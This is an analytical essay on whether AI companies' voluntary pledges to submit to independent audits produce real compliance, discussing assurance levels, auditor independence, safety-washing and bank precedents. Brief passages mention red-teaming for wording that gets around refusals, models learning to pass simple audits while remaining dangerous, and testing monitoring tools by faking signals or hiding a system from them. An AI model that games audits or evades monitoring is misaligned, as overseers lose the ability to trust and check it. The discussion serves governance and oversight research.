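# Committing to be audited: whether AI companies' voluntary safety pledges lead to substantive compliance

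## What it means to promise an audit, and what AI audits can do today

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. These companies check much of their own work. They test new models for dangerous abilities, decide which safeguards to apply and publish summaries of the results. Since 2023 they have also made public promises about safety that no law required, known as pledges or voluntary commitments.

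Some of these pledges concern independent audits, in which an outside party examines a company's systems, records and conduct and reports whether its claims hold up. Finance, aviation, nuclear power and the drug industry all use such audits or inspections, with standards maintained by an independent body. AI has no such body, so a company that promises an audit today promises something that nobody has fully worked out. A current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company should partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that the document neither identifies the auditors nor sets detailed technical standards for what they must test.

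A promise like this one is an intent-to-be-audited commitment, in which a company publicly promises to undergo an independent audit before anyone has settled the methods, the standards or the auditors. In practice, it matters whether the company later goes through with the audit and whether it does so because it promised to.

### Four promises that sound alike

Companies make at least three other promises that are easy to confuse with a promise of audit. The examples in this table are invented.

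| Promise | Example | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| To undergo an audit | "We will submit our safety and security practices to an independent audit and publish its conclusions." | Some agreement on what counts as an audit, then the auditor's report |
| To meet a safety standard | "We will release no model that scores above 5% on this test of help with weapons." | A measurement against the standard |
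| To let outsiders test a model | "We will give outside testers access to each new model two weeks before release." | Word from the testers on dates and access |
| To publish a safety policy | "By June we will publish a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards." | A web browser |

A company can keep any one of these promises and break the rest. For example, it can publish a good policy and ignore it, or give testers access to a model and release it before they finish.

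A promise to be audited is also odd because it doesn't commit the company to any particular result. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, draw a comparison with accounting: if auditors find that a firm's debts exceed its assets, the firm may be insolvent, but the audit has still succeeded. Similarly, an AI company that pledges an audit promises to let outsiders examine it, and it could keep that pledge fully and still receive a terrible report.

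"Intent to be audited" is a description, not an established term. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, a 2024 preprint by Manheim, Martin and colleagues, would be a natural source for it, but neither the preprint nor the 2025 journal version uses the phrase or calls for companies to pledge audits before the methods exist. The closest passage offers the pharmaceutical industry's explicit commitments to ongoing audits, with published results, as a guide for AI. That is a weak precedent for an early pledge, because the US Food and Drug Administration already requires regular inspections of drug makers, and a drug company that commits to them knows roughly what they involve. The paper instead proposes a standing board that writes and revises audit standards. The preprint even calls creating more standards "actively harmful", because inconsistent and quickly outdated rules pile up. It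 is unclear who first proposed pledging an audit before the method exists.

### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims. The audit provides assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence that the organization's information is accurate or that the organization meets the standards that apply to it. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model can or will do. An evaluator might ask a model to write working code for a cyberattack a hundred times and count the successes. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, for instance by looking for wording that gets around the model's refusals.

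An auditor may use both techniques, but some claims can't be checked with either. Suppose a company claims that it releases no model until its safety team has signed off. Testing the model can't show whether this is true. An auditor would have to request the decision records for recent releases, compare the sign-off and release dates, and interview the people who signed.

People use "audit" to mean different things, which could matter when reading a pledge closely. Manheim and colleagues count red-teaming, and even checks by a developer's own staff, as forms of AI auditing. On that definition, a company could call its ordinary internal testing an audit. But they are scathing about relying on internal checks alone, writing that it would be "farcical" for a business to refuse an outside audit of its accounts because it had checked them itself.

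The case for independent audits is mostly about incentives. Delaying a release costs a developer money, and the employees who judge the risk work for people who want the product out. Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of this problem, since an auditor whose fee does not depend on the findings may still hope for the next contract. AI auditors also often depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the model. In financial auditing, a common warning threshold is a single client providing more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm specializing in frontier AI might struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier companies to audit. Many of the people best qualified to do the audits also own shares in one of those companies.

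Access to non-public information matters because an auditor with only an ordinary customer's access could assess the public product accurately and still miss other weaknesses at the company. For example, the company may guard its flagship product well but run a less restricted version of the model internally for research. An engineer may relax a filter the week after the auditors leave. Or the company may defend its public interface well but protect its model weights poorly. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

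Companies have reasonable fears about letting outsiders see such things. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may work inside the company under confidentiality agreements if those agreements are public, so that readers of an audit know what the auditor was not allowed to tell them.

### The four assurance levels

"Audited" can therefore mean anything from a few weeks of remote testing to permanent inspection. The most developed attempt to grade these differences came in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. AVERI promotes frontier AI audits and plans pilots, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to be the auditor itself. A research paper that accompanied the launch set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an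 audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through its programming interface; the model's written reasoning; a little internal documentation | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable, with early pilots done |
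| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; sample logs; safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years, without a break | The full internals of every model; live monitoring; anything else the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
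| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That the hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team reads documents the company provides and runs its own tests, with the option to turn off the filters that block harmful requests. It might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The team can catch an obvious mismatch between a company's policy and its documents, but it cannot tell whether the documents match what people actually do, or detect a model the company never mentioned. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likened this level to the external evaluations that AI labs already use.

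At AAL-2, the auditor stops relying on the company's word and gathers direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers get. It also reads release checklists and asks staff how decisions are made in practice. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not sophisticated fraud.

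To reach AAL-3, auditors need the authority to look at any system, process or decision over several years. They also need reliable compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has the resources to do so well. Its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

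The January framework recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It rates AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. The best existing work had reached AAL-1. One of the first examples was a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Rough and very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

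The scale comes from people who want more auditing and who describe its definitions as preliminary sketches. Its dates for the upper levels depend on investment that may not arrive. The scale is still useful for interpreting pledges. A company that promises "an independent audit" without naming a level could point to a few weeks of AAL-1 work and claim to have kept its promise, even though some standards in other fields would not count that work as an audit.

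The levels also don't settle a dispute over how to treat a flaw that the company fixes during the audit. Under AVERI's framework, the auditor and company are expected to cooperate, and the company may make repairs before the results come out. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the failure even if the company has fixed it, because a company that submits an unsafe system and expects the audit to catch the problem has already failed to build a safe one. The two positions are compatible if the published report lists the repairs, but an early pledge is unlikely to be that detailed.

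### How far the methods have come in 2026

At the start of the year, most outside assessors of frontier AI had no more access than the public. Each assessment covered a single model at one point in time, and companies often updated the model afterwards without seeking another assessment. The contracts were confidential, and sometimes so was the assessor's name. The AI Evaluator Forum had published a first standard, AEF-1, on the terms of such work, including disclosure of the assessor's identity, conflicts of interest and limits on access. But there was no generally accepted list of criteria detailed enough for auditing a frontier company.

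California has since adopted two laws regulating AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Neither requires an AI company to be audited. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who conducts an AI audit for compliance with state law must register from January 2029, though a later executive order brings some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Each report must state the audit's scope, results and remediation measures. When registering, auditors supply their own operating procedures, with references to existing standards such as those of the International Organization for Standardization.

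Access has improved at one company at least. After the White House accord, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. On paper, some of this access goes well past AAL-2, and AVERI's scale does not include inspection of training data until AAL-4. However, each organization has a defined task, such as METR's two assessments of alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which falls far short of the authority to examine anything. The organizations have yet to report, so it is too early to assign these engagements a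 level.

The deeper difficulty is that, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Manheim and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when programmers released AutoGPT, a tool that chained several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. No internal audit had tested for this ability, because people had assumed that a model that only outputs text could not have it. An audit that followed a method set in 2022 would have missed it too.

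### From signature to verified compliance

When a chief executive signs a pledge to have the company's security audited, the signature does not by itself change who can copy the model weights.

Six months later the company hires a security firm to spend two weeks attacking its customer-facing website, then posts the firm's letter online. The letter may be accurate, but if nobody looked at the weight storage or the training infrastructure, this is symbolic compliance, because the company has produced the document the pledge called for without changing the practice the pledge was about.

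Substantive compliance means changing practice in the way the pledge promised. Here the company would give the auditor access to its storage systems, incident records and engineering staff, let the auditor choose what to inspect, and accept a report that it cannot rewrite. The company might do all this and still have poor security. Repairing what the auditor finds is a separate promise, which a careful pledge would include.

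Compliance is verified once an outsider with adequate access has confirmed it. The auditor is the obvious person to do this, and a good audit report states its scope, its assurance level and any request for access that the company refused, so that readers can tell a two-week website test from a thorough audit. How much the auditor can confirm depends on the assurance level. If the company claims that only twelve engineers can access the model weights, an AAL-1 team would largely have to rely on the company's statement, while an AAL-2 team could check the access logs, provided they fell within its sample. Confirming that an audit took place does not show that the pledge caused it, since the company may already have planned to hire auditors when it made the promise.

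In US finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies by setting standards and inspecting their work. Congress created it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. AVERI's framework recommends a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

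## The case for committing before audit methods are mature

Proposals to audit AI companies before audit methods are mature date back to at least 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed giving outside auditors secure access to private information so that they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. They acknowledged that "techniques and best practices have not yet been established for auditing AI systems", but thought the work could start from general frameworks that safety-critical industries already had for linking a claim to the arguments and evidence behind it.

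However, they asked for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, not for companies to pledge them. This supports early work on auditing, but the case for an early pledge needs further argument.

Audit methods were still missing four years later. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) reported Senator John Hickenlooper's call for qualified third parties to audit generative AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, had a framework for managing AI risk but did not certify or validate AI products.

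Business groups used this gap to argue against compulsory audits. *Required Evaluations* (2024), published by NTIA, a US agency that had asked for public comments on AI accountability, records several of their objections. The trade group TechNet called a mandate for independent audits premature. HRPA, commenting on AI in employment, said mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias did not yet exist. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

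When pledges are voluntary, a small company that can't afford an audit needn't promise one. But an audit without a settled method may still mean little. NTIA accepted that under-developed standards make audits less useful and give customers and the public less assurance.

Supporters of early commitment reply that methods won't mature while everyone waits for them. Waiting has also worked badly in other fields. Brundage roughly compared technologies and found that outside scrutiny usually either jumps after an incident that kills many people or grows over decades. He had AI systems produce the scores and tells readers not to take the details too seriously, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also notes that oversight in many industries began only after major disasters.

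### Bringing auditors and money into the field

Most experts in frontier AI safety work for the companies that build the models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill requiring independent verification, would change this by creating a market for engineers, cybersecurity researchers, auditors and eventually insurers.

A pledge might do the same on a smaller scale. If several large developers promised audits within three years, an accounting firm would have a reason to start hiring machine learning engineers now. Universities could supply some of the staff. Brundage and colleagues (2026) point out that many graduate students and academic researchers already have the technical skills and could use the income.

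But companies can back out of a pledge, so it creates less reliable demand for audits than a law does. One commenter told NTIA that companies have few incentives to buy external audits unless the law, clients or partners demand them. Another thought that market incentives, if they had any effect, would probably favor lax audits. A burst of demand could therefore attract lax auditors, and Brundage himself worries about firms churning out "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines.

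The 2026 paper proposes publishing regular measurements of how many audits the field can perform and how good they are. For example, researchers could check whether two auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Insurers, customers and legislators could then demand only what competent auditors can supply.

That helps with quality but doesn't make the customers more reliable. An accounting firm would be right to discount an unfunded promise. The demand argument is therefore fairly strong if a company starts paying auditors or funding their training when it pledges, but weak if it only signs.

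A company can also remove some obstacles immediately. Small auditors may turn down the riskiest systems because they fear a lawsuit over an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues want carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but they note that even before any legislature acts, developers could promise not to retaliate.

### Preparing the company

Suppose a company decides in 2028 to let auditors examine how it approved a model in 2026. The auditors will want to know who approved the release, which version the safety team tested and what the team saw. If nobody kept those records, the auditors won't be able to recover them, even with an excellent audit method.

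*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term "auditability" for the features that make an audit possible, including the availability and traceability of data, decisions and processes. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies develop requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. They also asked at least one AI lab to measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project. AAL-3 audits would depend on records like these.

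Companies must also decide how auditors will get access. Brundage gives mundane examples of open questions, such as whether conversations about training should happen on site and whether auditors should use company laptops. Companies can copy the arrangements they already use to share sensitive material with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, but adapting these for model weights and training data takes time.

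A company that prepares early has to guess what a future auditor will want. It might spend heavily on the wrong logs, or keep records that mainly make it look careful.

Some of what auditors will need is easy to predict, though. Under almost any method, they will ask for release dates, model versions, incident reports and the names of the people who made decisions. Manheim and colleagues add registers of known risks, protected channels for staff to report failures, and clear procedures for stopping training. They would treat it as a warning sign if a company had no record of catching its own failures.

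A company could do all of this without announcing anything. A pledge might help the safety team win the budget for it, since the team could point to the chief executive's public promise of an audit. This is plausible, but it is a guess about internal politics, not a finding from comparing companies that pledged with companies that didn't.

### Making refusal visible

If a company has promised an audit, its employees, customers and critics can ask why it hasn't happened, whereas a company that never promised one can decline quietly. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues saw a similar use for the ethics principles that more than 80 AI organizations had published. They wrote that publishing principles establishes criteria that a developer "concedes are appropriate for evaluating its behavior", though they thought the principles far from sufficient because they are abstract and nobody reliably enforces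 them.

However, a company that pledges early to be audited can put off the audit by saying every year that the standards aren't ready, and it may be right every year. Outsiders might also struggle to tell whether it is preparing in good faith. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes this difficulty with an earlier set of voluntary commitments, where even companies that claimed comprehensive testing did not reveal what they had tested for or found.

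Audits are somewhat easier to track than internal tests, because a reporter without access to the model can still ask a company to name its auditor and publish the report. Immature methods also become a less convincing excuse once a competitor has completed a serious audit. So the pledge makes a flat refusal more visible, but it does much less to expose a company that stalls or hires an undemanding auditor.

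### Learning from pilots

Brundage and colleagues ask the most advanced AI companies to pilot AAL-3 audits and later AAL-4 audits, although neither level is feasible yet. The only way to find out which procedures work inside a frontier company is to try them in one. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to go first because those companies' systems will be the first to pose the greatest risks.

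The first AAL-3 pilots could use methods that need no new technology. A company could vet a few auditors intensively and give them at least as much access as its employees have. US regulators already embed staff at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. The company could also divide its most sensitive information among several auditors so that no single person sees everything. These methods would be hard to scale, but companies could start using them now.

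Other pilots would test new tools. With proof-of-training techniques, a company could show how it used its computing power without handing over the model. A data diode, a one-way link, could send a small, agreed stream of information out of a data center while blocking incoming commands. The paper also proposes that independent teams attack these tools, for example by faking their signals or building a hidden system that evades monitoring. Researchers still have a long way to go. They have run an evaluation in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other, but only on a small language model.

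Pilot audits can also do harm. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence among possible limitations of audits, and the public may mistake an experimental audit for assurance that a system is safe. Manheim and colleagues warn that if a company repeatedly tests a model against simple audits during development, the model may learn to pass them while the underlying danger remains.

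To limit this, the auditors can write down their questions and measures before they see any results, and the company can agree not to train on the test material. With these precautions, even a pilot that goes badly is informative, because the next auditor can learn from a documented refusal of access what to negotiate for. Legislators can also examine the pilot as a prototype before they write a law. Piloting is therefore the strongest argument for committing early, since the other three depend more on the company's good faith.

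### Promising a process instead of a test result

An early promise could easily lock in the wrong thing. Manheim and colleagues think fixed audit standards do harm partly because they don't change as the technology does.

They give ChatGPT as an example. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the underlying model, let users submit images and added image generation, so a standard suited to the original product would soon have missed much of what it could do. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that writes code might pose no bioweapons risk today but pose one later, when it can work with better biological design tools. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* suggests that a new government safety standard could become irrelevant within months.

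A fixed test also gives developers a target. If a rule sets a maximum risk score and lowering the score costs money, a company has a reason to stop just below the maximum. If the questions leak into the training data, the model can learn the answers before the test.

Suppose a company promises that an auditor will confirm its models score below 5% on a weapons test. Two years later, the questions may have leaked, or the test may cover methods that no longer matter. The company could then keep its promise and still tell the public almost nothing. A promise to let a qualified outsider choose what to examine and publish the conclusions should stay useful for longer. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditing have "durable goals but evolving practices".

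Manheim and colleagues would have their proposed standing board decide what those practices are and issue new guidance as new problems arose, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for accounting in the United States. The AI board would set broad principles, add minimum rules under them and adapt the guidance to particular uses. For example, a model that designs dental implants would face stricter checks than one that designs objects for online games.

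Under the proposal, a coalition of companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies would decide the board's funding and structure. This gives AI companies a reason to take part early, but also a chance to set the standards they will be judged by, which the same paper criticizes in industry-led efforts. A pledge to follow an independent board's evolving standards would fit the proposal much better than a pledge to meet a standard the company chose.

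Manheim and colleagues say that an audit should report facts rather than impose requirements, but that it must also be possible to fail one. These demands seem to conflict. Suppose a company tells its auditors that it trained a model without copyrighted books, and the auditors find thousands of them. The auditors would report that the books are there, and regulators or the public could decide what should follow. The company would still fail the audit because its statement was false. Deleting the books wouldn't undo that failure, since the company may have misled the auditors about other things too.

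A promise to follow a process also has a weakness, because a company can keep it by following a feeble process. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage companies to shop for a favorable opinion and auditors to cut corners. Fixed tests are therefore still useful. Manheim and colleagues want standards bodies to define tests that models must pass before development or release continues. A standards body could replace a bad test, whereas a company that had written the test into its pledge would be stuck with it.

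### What a pledge reveals about the company

A pledge might also help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones if careless companies were less willing to make it. A small model illustrates when this would work. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the works above.

A company that pledges gets a benefit *b* immediately, such as praise or easier relations with regulators. Later, with probability *p*, a proper audit becomes possible. The company must then either honor its pledge at cost *c* or break it at cost *r*, which might include bad press and lost customers. It will choose whichever is cheaper. If the audit never becomes possible, the company pays nothing. It therefore pledges if

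*b* > *p* × min(*c*, *r*)

where min(*c*, *r*) is the smaller of the two costs.

Let *b* be 4 for every company. An audit costs a careful company 3, because its practices are already sound. The audit costs 20 for a careless company, which would have to fix a lot or publish embarrassing findings. The table shows each company's expected gain from pledging, which is *b* minus the expected cost.

| Chance of audit (*p*) | Cost of breaking pledge (*r*) | Careful company's gain | Careless company's gain | Result |
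|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 | Both pledge, and both break the pledge if the audit becomes possible |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −2 | Only the careful company pledges, and it honors the pledge |
| 0.2 | 12 | 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 | 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 1.6 | Both pledge, but only the careful company would honor the pledge |

Suppose that half of all companies are careful. In the first and third cases, an outsider who learns that a company has pledged should still put the chance that it is careful at 50%. In the second case, the chance rises to 100%, because no careless company would pledge.

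The second and third cases differ only in how likely the audit is. With *r* at 12, the careless company declines to pledge only if *p* is at least one in three. Below that, the immediate praise is worth more to the company than avoiding a penalty that will probably never come. A pledge therefore provides less information about a company when an audit is less likely. This is a problem for early pledges, because companies make them when an audit is least likely.

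A harsher penalty only partly solves this. Once *r* exceeds 20, the careless company would rather go through with the audit than break its pledge, so its expected cost can't rise above 20*p*. If *p* is below 0.2, that is less than the benefit of 4, and the company will pledge however large the penalty is. But with *r* above 20, it would honor the pledge if the audit became possible. A strong enough penalty can therefore change what a company does even when no one can tell from the pledge what kind of company it is.

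Upfront costs work better as a signal. In the third case, the careless company expects to gain only 1.6 from pledging. If pledging also required it to spend 2 immediately on proper records and access for auditors, it would not pledge. The careful company could spend the same amount and still gain from pledging.

The model treats *p* as fixed, but companies can influence it. If they fund auditors and host pilots, a proper audit becomes more likely and outsiders can learn more from their pledges. A careless company that has already received praise for its pledge has the opposite incentive, because it saves money for as long as the methods stay immature.

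## The case that early pledges replace action

A skeptic would expect most AI companies that pledge an audit to behave like the careless company in the model above, even if they made the pledge honestly.

### Decoupling and safety-washing

Organizations often make formal promises that have little effect on their daily work, which researchers call decoupling. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because society expects them, and that this brings legitimacy and resources even if it makes the work no more efficient. For example, a company's economic analyses may reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them.

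An expected procedure can get in the way of the work. Suppose an AI company's safety policy calls for a month of review, but the product team has to launch in two weeks. The company can keep both the policy and the launch date as long as nobody checks whether the launch followed the policy. Meyer and Rowan wrote that such organizations rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation.

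An organization can more easily substitute a pledge for action when outsiders struggle to judge its product. Customers can inspect a car, but they have a harder time telling from a graduate whether a school teaches well. Frontier AI is more like the school, since a customer who gets good answers from a model can't see who has access to its weights.

A company's promise to undergo an independent audit can prolong the reliance on good faith that the audit itself should end. People may trust the company more once it has agreed to be audited, even though nobody has inspected anything yet.

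Safety-washing is more about reputation. *Beware safety-washing* (2023) defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company makes safety a high priority, when it isn't or doesn't. The term is modeled on greenwashing, as when hotels asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved on laundry. One tactic the essay describes is to set up a safety team and feature it in the media but give it little power.

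A company can decouple without safety-washing. If its leaders sincerely promise an audit and nobody arranges one, the company has decoupled its promise from its work, but no one has set out to mislead. If the company then advertises the promise as evidence that its models are safe, it is safety-washing. The machine learning paper *Safety Washing* uses the term differently, for evaluation methods that systematically overestimate how safe language models are, and an honest company could use such methods too. Audits may have the same problem, and Manheim and colleagues propose their standards board partly so that AI auditing does not "devolve into safety washing".

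*What is Safety* (Zou, Lima and De, 2026) analyzes 75 safety documents from three major generative AI companies. It concludes that their language strengthens the companies' legitimacy and makes it seem normal for safety to be experimental. The documents also spread responsibility among companies, users and governments but leave it unclear who is accountable. An audit pledge with no date or method would fit this pattern. The study covers only what the companies wrote, so it can't show whether their conduct fell short of it.

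### How a pledge could take the place of an audit

Companies can get most of the credit for a pledge on the day they make it. The six companies that signed the White House accord could present themselves as open to outside scrutiny as soon as they signed, although the accord named no auditors. *Beware safety-washing* lists a "thwarted incentive" among the harms of such publicity, because a company that already enjoys public approval has less reason to do the work that would justify it.

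The company can then give the excuse that audit methods aren't ready. According to Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, organizations may explain an unmet ambition by calling it a work in progress, saying that new information forced a change of course, or blaming circumstances outside their control. Immature audit methods fit the last of these explanations well.

The excuse is only partly true, because AAL-1 audits are already feasible. A company that never specified an audit level can decline these limited audits by saying it is waiting for more thorough ones.

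A company that pledges early can also influence the audit by choosing the auditor, paying the fee and negotiating the scope. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, for instance, give each one a defined task. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that a developer shopping among verifiers will find a lenient one. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for a favorable credit rating and the rating agencies came under pressure to be lenient. Weil is criticizing proposals in which the government would license the verifiers. A voluntary pledge provides even less protection, because the auditor may not have a license that the government could revoke.

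Supporters of private verification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a respected safety certifier that manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. The arrangement still works now that manufacturers pay, because people who buy toasters are usually the ones at risk of being burned, so they want strict tests. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers. This is a good reason to expect AI assessors to be lenient, though Weil gives no example of one that has been.

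Christensen and colleagues describe a subtler form of influence, in which organizations may adopt terms such as "accountability" and "transparency" early, hoping that their own interpretation becomes the common standard. If the first AI companies to pledge call a few weeks of remote testing an audit, later ones will find it easy to do the same.

Pledges may also make critics relax. In a comment on *Beware safety-washing*, one reader complained that people worried about catastrophic AI risk had been "far too placated" by the safety teams at leading AI companies. A promised audit might have the same effect on journalists and legislators, who could conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. One comment is weak evidence, and the effect is hard to check because nobody can observe the pressure that would have built up without the pledge.

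### Why talk might bind the speaker

Other researchers see more value in promises that go beyond current practice. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an earlier article by Christensen and colleagues on corporate social responsibility (CSR, companies' social, environmental and ethical efforts), argues that a gap between a company's words and its actions can stimulate improvement. They use "aspirational talk" to mean an organization describing itself in a way that its current practices can't yet live up to. An intent-to-be-audited commitment is often aspirational talk, since the company presents itself as open to inspection before anyone has inspected it.

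A public promise makes a missing audit more visible. On this theory, it may also lead managers who don't want to look like hypocrites to start arranging the audit. Christensen and colleagues think this is more likely when someone with authority makes the promise publicly and a critical audience keeps watching.

They support this with other researchers' case studies. One found that the way Shell talked about sustainable development influenced what it did. Lisa Koep found that Irish food companies with ambitious claims felt uneasy and feared failing, which she thought could motivate them to work harder. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* reports that an executive she interviewed called public statements a "commitment device".

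These cases make the mechanism believable, but Christensen and colleagues don't claim that the Shell result holds generally. Koep's interviewees were CSR professionals, who have an obvious reason to think that CSR statements matter.

The same theory also explains how such talk fails. Managers can deny any particular reading of a promise that is vague enough. This can backfire, as when BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" attracted parodies and increased pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels, though such pressure doesn't guarantee a phase-out. Audiences may also get bored. Christensen and colleagues use the term "aspirational inflation" for ambitious claims piling up until people stop expecting the next one to matter. AI companies have been making safety pledges since 2023, so a new one may already have this problem.

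The theory should work better for an audit pledge than for most talk about corporate social responsibility, because an audit pledge is more specific and easier to track. But this depends on people continuing to ask about the audit, and skeptics expect them to stop.

### Creeping commitment at the banks

The most detailed case comes from banking. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of financing projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched it in June 2003, after campaigners targeted four of them. By September 2011 it had 70 adopters, and since 2006 about 80 percent of international project lending had followed it, at least officially.

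Campaigners complained that a bank could join just by issuing a press release. Interviewees said a bank could get around the rules by inventing risk grades such as B+ to keep a project out of the strictest category, or by restructuring a loan as corporate finance, which the principles didn't cover. An employee of one member bank had met people from another who were surprised to learn that their bank needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

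Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews and analyzed more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years, the banks mostly talked about how many others had joined and why joining made business sense. From 2007 they talked more about implementation and transparency, which campaigners had been demanding for years. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", because a bank that publicly adopts its critics' values finds it harder to dismiss their demands. They think it leads to creeping commitment, in which the bank gradually starts doing what it said it would.

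Some of the pressure came from the banks' own staff. Banks needed employees to apply the principles, and some of those employees pushed for broader changes, occasionally with help from campaigners. An AI company that hired someone to prepare for a promised audit might similarly gain an employee with a professional interest in the audit taking place. Some banks that stayed out said they worried the principles "may get out of control", which suggests that they, at least, expected signing to have consequences.

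However, most of this evidence is about what banks said. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that individual banks changed their practices, and that they can't tell whether the criticism caused the change in language. Many of the banks' new statements described intentions. One campaigner said that banks usually resisted a demand, then came back years later with a weaker version, such as a working group.

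Moderate campaigners also became less critical as the banks' language changed, and even praised some of the banks. Haack and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides were coming to agree. A skeptic could say the pressure fell before anyone had confirmed that the lending had improved. The study didn't measure the lending, so it can't show which reading is right.

The study also suggests that easy entry may have helped, since strict requirements might have limited the standard to a small group of banks. So a pledge might still change the companies that sign it, even if signing is too easy to work as a signal.

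Creeping commitment is hard to refute because a supporter can always say that the commitment is still growing. The banks would have been evidence against it if their reports had improved for a decade while they kept financing the same kinds of projects, or if banks that never signed had improved just as quickly. Comparable evidence for AI would be a company that published more about its audit plans every year but never gave auditors more than AAL-1 access. Speed also matters, because the banks took about four years to change how they talked, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

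A company's public commitments can also discourage the employees who might otherwise enforce them. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that employees may scrutinize a company's rhetoric at first but disengage if the company only repeats it. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* examines a cosmetics company with an award-winning sustainability record, where high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations and failing to meet those expectations could look like hypocrisy. If an AI company's safety staff gave up or left for this reason, the company would lose some of the people best placed to hold it to its pledge.

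### The questions that divide the two views

Four questions about what companies do after they sign would help to settle the disagreement.

1. Do signatories do more than they otherwise would? To avoid a selection effect, researchers would have to compare them with similar companies that didn't sign, and with what the signatories were already doing or planning. Even a perfect score on the 2023 White House commitments wouldn't be enough, since a company may have promised only what it already did.

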